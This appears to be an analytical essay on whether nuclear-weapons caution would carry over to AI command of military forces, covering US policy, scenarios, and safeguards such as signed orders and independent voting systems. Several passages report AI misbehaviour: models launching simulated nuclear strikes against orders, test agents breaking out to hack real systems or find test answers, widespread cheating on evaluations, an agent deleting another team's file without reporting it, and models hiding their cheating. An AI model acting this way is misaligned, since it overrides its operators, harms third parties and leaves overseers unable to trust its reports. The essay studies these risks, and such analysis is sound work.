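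This is a serious problem for the transfer argument. Officers who have learned that holding back decisions loses battles may see nothing strange in giving an AI system an objective and letting it work out the details. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026) describes how an order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller orders as it passes down the ranks. Torges thinks software could take over that work one layer at a time. In the first stage, already under way, a crewed aircraft directs a few autonomous drones. In the next, a lead system would receive an order to suppress the air defenses in an area and coordinate a swarm by itself.

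But mission command also gives officers a reason to refuse AI command. It delegates decisions to people whom the commander has trained and trusts, and whom a court-martial can punish. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Torges argues that this small amount of independence stops a bad order from the top from spreading through the whole force. A perfectly obedient AI system would remove that independence.

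AI could also replace mission command with more centralized control. A general whose software can direct every drone might take back decisions that captains now make, which would keep the general in command but leave fewer people in a position to object.

### What current rules allow

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that a new version might retain "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the 2023 version has none.

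Parts of the directive resemble nuclear safety rules. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Designers must protect it against tampering. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from its operator. Some weapons don't need the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles.

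The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive's most important feature for AI command may be that it excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that gives human pilots their bombing targets could therefore fall outside it while influencing thousands of strikes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating a software-run "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to the more basic difficulty that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

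On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum keeps the previous administration's language about human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment.

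NSPM-11 contains a version of the always/never dilemma. It requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but it also requires that no company or enemy be able to switch off a system that troops depend on. A remote off switch would help stop a malfunctioning system, but it would also let anyone who captured the switch disarm the force. The memorandum addresses this by denying companies and enemies access to the switch, much as American officials once kept unlocking codes from allies.

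The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which on a plain reading excludes AI systems. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability with military commanders instead of outside regulators. A general would therefore remain responsible for what the software did, but could still let it make most of the decisions.

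The rules for choosing targets may be changing too. The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, presents the doctrine as already moving people from starting strikes to supervising strikes that AI starts. That probably overstates the change. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western press reports, describes AI starting actions under human control as a possible future and says that people start them under the present rules. Even this milder version counts against the transfer argument, because American planners have apparently written into official doctrine that the speed of war might require AI to start actions.

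### AI in the Iran war

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) finds that the Pentagon used AI in Iran mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning, and that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to such work. The main tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence and recommends targets. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting. Maven's use in Iran does not count as AI command under the definition used here.

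On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the system, though Maven's exact role is still in question. Palantir then upgraded Maven to re-check the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

The armed forces kept using the system after Minab, which looks very different from the caution they show with nuclear weapons. But they at first responded similarly to nuclear accidents, and kept armed bombers on airborne alert for seven years after the Goldsboro accident. The response to Minab is therefore fairly weak evidence about what the Pentagon would do after repeated or larger failures.

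It does suggest a likely first response, in which officials describe a wrong target as a data problem and fix the data without asking whether officers were approving recommendations too quickly to catch the mistake. In a CNN story carried by ABC17 News, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the choice facing a military as how fast to "run with scissors".

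Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose name suggests more machine control than the plan contains. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer would lead it and that its purpose is to get drones and robots into use quickly. Hegseth wants to move buying decisions closer to front-line units, which fits the spirit of mission command.

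An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 sets a goal for the Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. The plan is strong evidence that the Pentagon wants many more autonomous weapons, but it provides little evidence about whether generals would let an AI system command those weapons.

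### Who would apply the lesson?

Civilians pushed for coded locks on nuclear weapons over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the armed forces came around partly because locks made it easier to disperse weapons. This history doesn't fit the fourth premise, which treats "institutions" as a single group that learned one lesson. If AI command follows the pattern set by the locks, civilians would have to push for limits, and military support would depend on whether the limits also helped in combat.

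In 2026 the White House is pressing for speed, a direction set by Hegseth's January AI strategy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on January 9 Hegseth told the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

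The dispute shows that the Pentagon will not let a supplier decide how it uses AI, so suppliers have lost influence as one possible source of limits. This does not mean the Pentagon has decided to use AI in fully autonomous weapons, since a customer can reject a restriction without planning to do what it forbids.

Congress has been more cautious. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write much of the 2023 directive into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, was among those who wanted this. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the Pentagon keep records of failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate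 levels of human judgment", but does not explain what those levels are.

The same bill contains the clearest evidence against the fourth premise. In it, senators from both parties proposed banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI elsewhere. They treated nuclear caution more as an exception than as a general lesson.

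Even the committee's limits might be hard to enforce, because the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

America's allies use similarly broad wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's call for appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility.

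### One drone swarm

Suppose an AI system directs 100 armed drones and has orders to destroy the air defenses in a 20-kilometer square within two hours. It chooses the targets and the routes, and nobody approves individual attacks.

The system might mistake a bus for a missile launcher or attack friendly troops. These errors could be terrible, but the damage would be limited because the swarm has 100 small warheads and its batteries will be flat in a few hours. If the commander loses contact, other units can keep fighting and can shoot the drones down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

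The swarm's operating conditions also favor delegation. The enemy will jam its radio links, and a drone that needs permission to act may be useless when it is cut off. Ordinary weapons testing, limits on time and area, and a responsible commander fit this case better than nuclear rules.

The location could change that judgment. If the square contained a Russian or Chinese early-warning radar, destroying it might convince that country's leaders that a nuclear attack had begun. A few small warheads could then lead to much more harm than their explosions alone would cause.

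### Most of a theater's forces

Suppose one AI system directs most of the American ships, aircraft, missiles and drones in the western Pacific. A human admiral sets its goals and receives its reports, but the system gives the orders.

A mistaken order could start a war with China, which has nuclear weapons. An enemy who hacked the system could freeze the force or turn it against its owner. Torges adds two internal dangers: a commander could use an obedient force to stage a coup, or the system could pursue its own goals. He argues that the risk depends on how few decision-makers, human or artificial, control a decisive share of the force.

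A simple calculation shows why concentration matters. Suppose 100 human commanders each lead one unit, and each has a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake during a war. On average, one unit suffers a disaster. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more units do is less than one in ten million. Now suppose a single AI system directs all 100 units and is ten times as reliable, with a 0.1% chance of a disastrous failure that affects them all. The average falls to a tenth of a unit, but the chance of losing all 100 at once is one in a thousand. (These figures are illustrative, and human commanders who share doctrine and intelligence would not be fully independent.)

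A military would choose the AI system if it looked at average losses, but it would keep the human commanders if it mainly feared a single catastrophe, as militaries do with nuclear weapons.

The theater system would also create a problem for "always". If it failed in the middle of a war, the admiral's staff would have to take over work they might not have done for years. The Senate committee's bill would require the Pentagon to study how using AI affects essential military skills.

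Experiments give some reason to worry that an AI commander would disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites 2025 tests of 12 language models by Xu and colleagues, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisors' commands. Those models are now old, and a simulated launch is only loosely related to directing a fleet. Still, the tests involved unauthorized use by a machine, a problem that locks designed to keep people from using weapons do not address.

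The reasons for nuclear caution mostly apply to an AI commanding a conventional fleet, but the conditions that made that caution practical do not. A fleet has to patrol, defend itself and respond every day, and a president can't authorize each of those actions with a code.

### Where the nuclear reasoning begins

The nuclear reasoning begins to apply when one failure could cause harm that the rest of the force and the government could not contain. The number of weapons is only a rough guide to this. A small swarm near a nuclear-warning radar may meet this condition even though an AI system that runs hundreds of supply trucks may not.

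If one system directs more than half the combat power in a region, the remaining forces may be unable to stop it. A smaller share could be enough, since a system that strikes first, or that controls fuel and communications, could defeat a larger force.

Links to nuclear command would also lower it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon program to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, in which AI helps interpret the data. The program also aims to integrate nuclear command and control. An error in a conventional command system could then affect what nuclear commanders see, even if no AI had authority over nuclear weapons.

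Shared software is easier to overlook. If 200 swarms under 200 different officers all run the same AI model, one flaw or hack could affect all of them on the same day, even though control looks widely spread. A military could reach theater scale this way without any official having approved it, because each office would have approved only one swarm.

### How strong is the case for transfer?

The best argument that the preference would carry over rests more on commanders' interest in keeping control than on their memory of nuclear history. Generals and presidents rarely want to give up command, and a system that might disobey or fall into enemy hands threatens their power. American policy already partly reflects this. The 2023 directive requires human judgment, NSPM-11 requires systems that people can correct, and the Senate committee wanted operators to be able to take manual control. Nuclear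 controls took decades to tighten, so loose rules in the first years of military AI do not prove that they will stay loose.

The preference might not carry over, because a force that waits for people to approve every move may lose to one that doesn't, possibly on the first day of a war. Tighter nuclear locks, by contrast, seldom had drawbacks that commanders could see. Conventional officers also learn to delegate, and cyber policy loosened even without a war. The civilians who once imposed restraint on the armed forces are now divided, and the White House is demanding faster adoption of AI.

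The nuclear lesson might also be the wrong one for AI. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers. An institution that copied nuclear practice could guard carefully against unauthorized users and still overlook the danger from the system itself.

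The argument that the preference would not carry over is clearly stronger for single swarms and defensive weapons, some of which the 2023 directive already allows to act without approval for each shot. For formal command of a theater, the preference is more likely to carry over than not, because an American president is unlikely to appoint an AI system in place of an admiral, and NSPM-11's definition of the chain of command would be an obstacle. The hardest situation to predict is one in which an admiral keeps the title while software makes most of the decisions. Nuclear history offers little guidance here because arming a weapon or handing over a code required someone to decide to do it, while an admiral's staff could gradually give up most of the command by rejecting fewer of the software's recommendations each month.

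## Nuclear-style safeguards for forces run by AI

Even if an admiral's staff approves everything its software recommends, the captains and pilots below might still question a bad order. If obedient machines replace those captains and pilots, nobody will be left to refuse it. Torges argues that a single point at the top could then control a decisive share of the force.

Torges thinks militaries could come to be run by AI without anyone planning it. Each step toward automation adds capability or saves money, and a military whose rival has automated may feel forced to follow. He looks to nuclear forces for safeguards because they already give a few people overwhelming power.

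### Three threats and three safeguards

Torges divides the threats into outside attackers who hack the force, insiders who use it to stage a coup, and misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended. Machines that obeyed every genuine order would fire on their own parliament if told to, whereas soldiers might refuse.

The table gives his three safeguards, with examples.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Nuclear model | Counterpart in an AI-run force |
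| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity of command | Forces act only on genuine orders | Codes in an Emergency Action Message | Each ship and drone checks a digital signature before acting |
| Containment | One compromised part reaches little of the force | Separate missile squadrons, in which other crews can block a launch | Separate keys and software, and a limit on how many units one system directs |
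| Soundness of command | Somebody checks orders from the top | The two-person rule and the duty to refuse illegal orders | A second official approves large operations, and machines refuse plainly illegal orders |

Integrity and containment mainly protect against outsiders and misaligned systems. Only soundness addresses a coup planned by a head of government, because the other two do little when the orders are genuine and the whole force is supposed to obey them.

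### Genuine orders and false information

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. A drone that checks signatures would ignore a forged order, much as a missile crew rejects a message with the wrong codes.

A missile crew needs very little information to do its job, but an AI commander has to read sensor data, intelligence reports and intercepted messages, some of which the enemy may have written. Misleading material could change what the system does even if every order it receives is genuine.

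Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, they succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. At 0.3% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A military network should give outsiders far fewer chances than a public contest, but a hostile government would put more effort into each one.

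### When containment fails

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reviews four tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

In one of these tests, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs such packages to scan them for malware. The package stole credentials through that system and reached more of the company's infrastructure.

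Human error made these cases possible. But in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed it. Containment is of little use to a general if a breach can go unnoticed for that long.

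### Copies are not independent voters

Weapon designers reach their one-in-a-million goal by combining two independent switches. A military might try to copy this by having two AI systems approve each major order.

Suppose each of two systems has probability p of approving a disastrous order, and a share b of those failures comes from a fault that both systems have. The chance that both fail is bp + ((1 − b)p)². With p = 0.001 and b = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000, which is about a hundred times the chance if the systems failed independently.

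| Share of faults in common | Two systems both fail | Three systems all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the systems share even 1% of their faults, adding a third to a pair does almost nothing to prevent a joint failure. Reducing the shared faults helps much more, since cutting them from 10% to 1% makes a joint failure of two systems about nine times rarer. These percentages are illustrative. Two copies of the same model that read the same reports might share nearly all their faults.

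Systems can also pick up bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 AI agents, built on six leading models, could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If two voters behaved this way and the second could see the first one's work, both would cheat in about 0.9% of cases (2% × 44%), compared with 0.04% if they acted independently.

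Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Blocking one system's bad order may not be enough to contain it if other systems can read it, so voters should decide separately, as the officers of two different launch centers do.

Models from different companies would help, but they may still share weaknesses. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A human voter is more independent than a second copy of the same model, unless that person relies on the same software. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this problem "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the diversity of thinking that lets people notice what a shared model misses.

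### Who holds the key?

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps unauthorized people from using a weapon. An AI commander would both hold the weapons and decide when to use them, so it is unclear where the lock should go. If the AI system has the codes, the lock does not restrain it. If a person has them, the system can move ships and propose attacks but cannot carry out the attacks. Keeping the codes with a person is safer, but it means the system is no longer fully in command.

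Nuclear forces also screen the people who hold keys. The nearest equivalent for AI is safety testing, and the Claude incidents show one of its difficulties. In 1979, officers at NORAD briefly mistook a simulated attack for a real one. The Claude models did the opposite and mistook real systems for simulated ones. Checking signatures would not have helped, because the testers had assigned the task.

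Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to poor operational security, but also to "motivated reasoning" and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

A military could attach a signed label to every operation, identifying it to the AI system as an exercise or real. But a system that could always distinguish tests from real operations might behave well only in tests. Testers could check for this by sometimes using false labels, but that would give the system reason to doubt the label in a war.

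Investigators can question a missile crew about a violation, but crews sometimes cover for each other, and AI systems may be no more forthcoming. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the British institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Inspectors would therefore need activity records that the system could not alter.

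### Nuclear targets and AI misconduct

AI commanders have no equivalent of the one-in-a-million goal for nuclear accidents, but several tests have measured how often AI agents break rules. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test for cheating, which puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

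| Subject | Rate | What the rate counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American nuclear weapon, design goal | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Nuclear detonations per accident |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan test runs with cheating |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Gray Swan test runs with cheating |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan test runs with cheating |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Gray Swan test runs with cheating |
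| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43, or 21% | British test runs in which unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations |
| Several Claude models | 4 in about 481 million | Records searched by Anthropic that showed serious break-ins |

The nuclear figure is a design goal for physical faults, while the AI figures are observed rates of misconduct, most of it far less harmful than a nuclear explosion. A 0.8% cheating rate therefore does not mean that a model is 8,000 times as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

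Claude's incident rate also depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity. Four incidents in 481 million records is less than one in 100 million, but in most of those records the model had no chance to break into anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000.

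Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the British tests, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the rate was more than one in five. Nuclear safety goals specify the conditions they apply to, such as storage or a fire, and a standard for military AI would have to do the same.

An AI that cheats on minor tasks is more like the missile officers who shared test answers at Malmstrom than like a warhead, because the concern with both is whether minor misconduct predicts something worse. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that minor cheating by a model is a warning about high-stakes settings. Vaid's study offers some experimental support: 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had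 not. However, the new problem was another test task, not a decision about the use of force.

Even a perfect score would fall far short of showing that failures are rare enough. The rule of three, used earlier for warning software, requires about three million runs without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. Weapon designers can avoid running that many tests by testing each switch separately and multiplying the failure rates, but nobody knows how to divide a language model into independent parts.

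### Would commanders accept the safeguards?

Torges expects commanders to favor integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it. He adds that a check on a commander typically needs that commander's consent.

Consistent with the prediction about soundness, American presidents have accepted two-person rules for missile crews but not a requirement that a second person approve their own orders. Nuclear practice is therefore a poor model for soundness at the top of the chain of command, where an AI-run force would need it most.

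The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticizes the Trump administration for pressuring Anthropic to drop its human-in-the-loop requirements. That dispute is weaker evidence because a government might reject a company's restriction but accept one from Congress.

The history of integrity supports Torges less well. The Joint Chiefs objected to coded locks, Strategic Air Command kept the Minuteman unlock codes in the launch centers until 1977, and missile submarines had no outside code until 1997. He could reply that these controls protected the president's authority by limiting the generals' authority. That suggests a more accurate version of his claim, which is that leaders welcome checks on their subordinates but resist checks on themselves. A general would probably want drones that obey only signed orders, but might object if the Pentagon held a key the general needed in battle.

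Torges's own account of why control becomes concentrated counts against his optimism about containment. Militaries connect their systems because an integrated force is faster and better coordinated, and one model is cheaper to buy and maintain than five. Separate software gives up some of these advantages and helps only when something goes wrong. Commanders will probably accept access limits more readily than separate software.

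They might also accept checks made before a war more easily than checks that could block an order during one. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that take account of AI. A similar review of a conventional force could look for shared software and missing barriers without giving anyone a veto in battle.

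### What "always" would require

For a nuclear missile, "always" means carrying out a single launch order. An AI-run force would receive many orders over weeks or months. It would have to understand the purpose of each, keep working when the enemy cut its communications, and stop when told to. A ceasefire is also a valid order, so a force that kept fighting after one would fail "always" by disobeying it and "never" by fighting without authorization.

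**Integrity.** Checking a signature takes almost no time, but a force that acts only on fresh signed orders becomes useless when its radio links fail. One compromise is to give each unit permission that expires unless headquarters renews it. Suppose a unit tries to renew every hour and jamming blocks 20% of attempts. If each permission lasts one hour, the unit has only a 17% chance of keeping its authority through eight attempts (0.8⁸). If each lasts four hours, the unit loses its authority only after four failures in a row, and the chance rises to more than 99%.

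The longer permission also has a price on the "never" side. If headquarters discovered that an enemy had taken over the unit and refused to renew, the unit could keep operating for up to four hours. (These figures are illustrative, and they assume that each attempt is independent. Jamming that lasted all afternoon would defeat either arrangement.)

**Containment.** Dividing the force makes large operations harder to coordinate. If an attack needs five separately controlled groups, and each is available 98% of the time, all five will be available only about 90% of the time. But division also supports the "always" requirement, because a software fault that grounds one group leaves the others able to fight.

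Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington worried that human checks could not keep up. Those checks would require fewer people than that suggests. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a statement from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, that it has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. If a second officer spent five minutes on each target, the checks would take about 417 hours, or the work of about 52 officers on eight-hour shifts.

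A large military could easily supply 52 officers. The delay is a bigger problem, since five minutes rarely matters in an attack on a bridge but is far too long to wait before shooting down an incoming missile. A second approval would therefore do the least harm if it were required for large decisions, such as opening a new front or committing more than a set share of the force, but not for immediate defense.

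Letting machines refuse illegal orders carries a different risk. When a commander gives human soldiers a doubtful order, some may refuse while others obey. If every unit runs the same model, they may all refuse or all obey. A faulty update that made the model too cautious could cause the whole force to refuse lawful orders at once. A commander could therefore have good reason to resist this check without wanting unlimited power.
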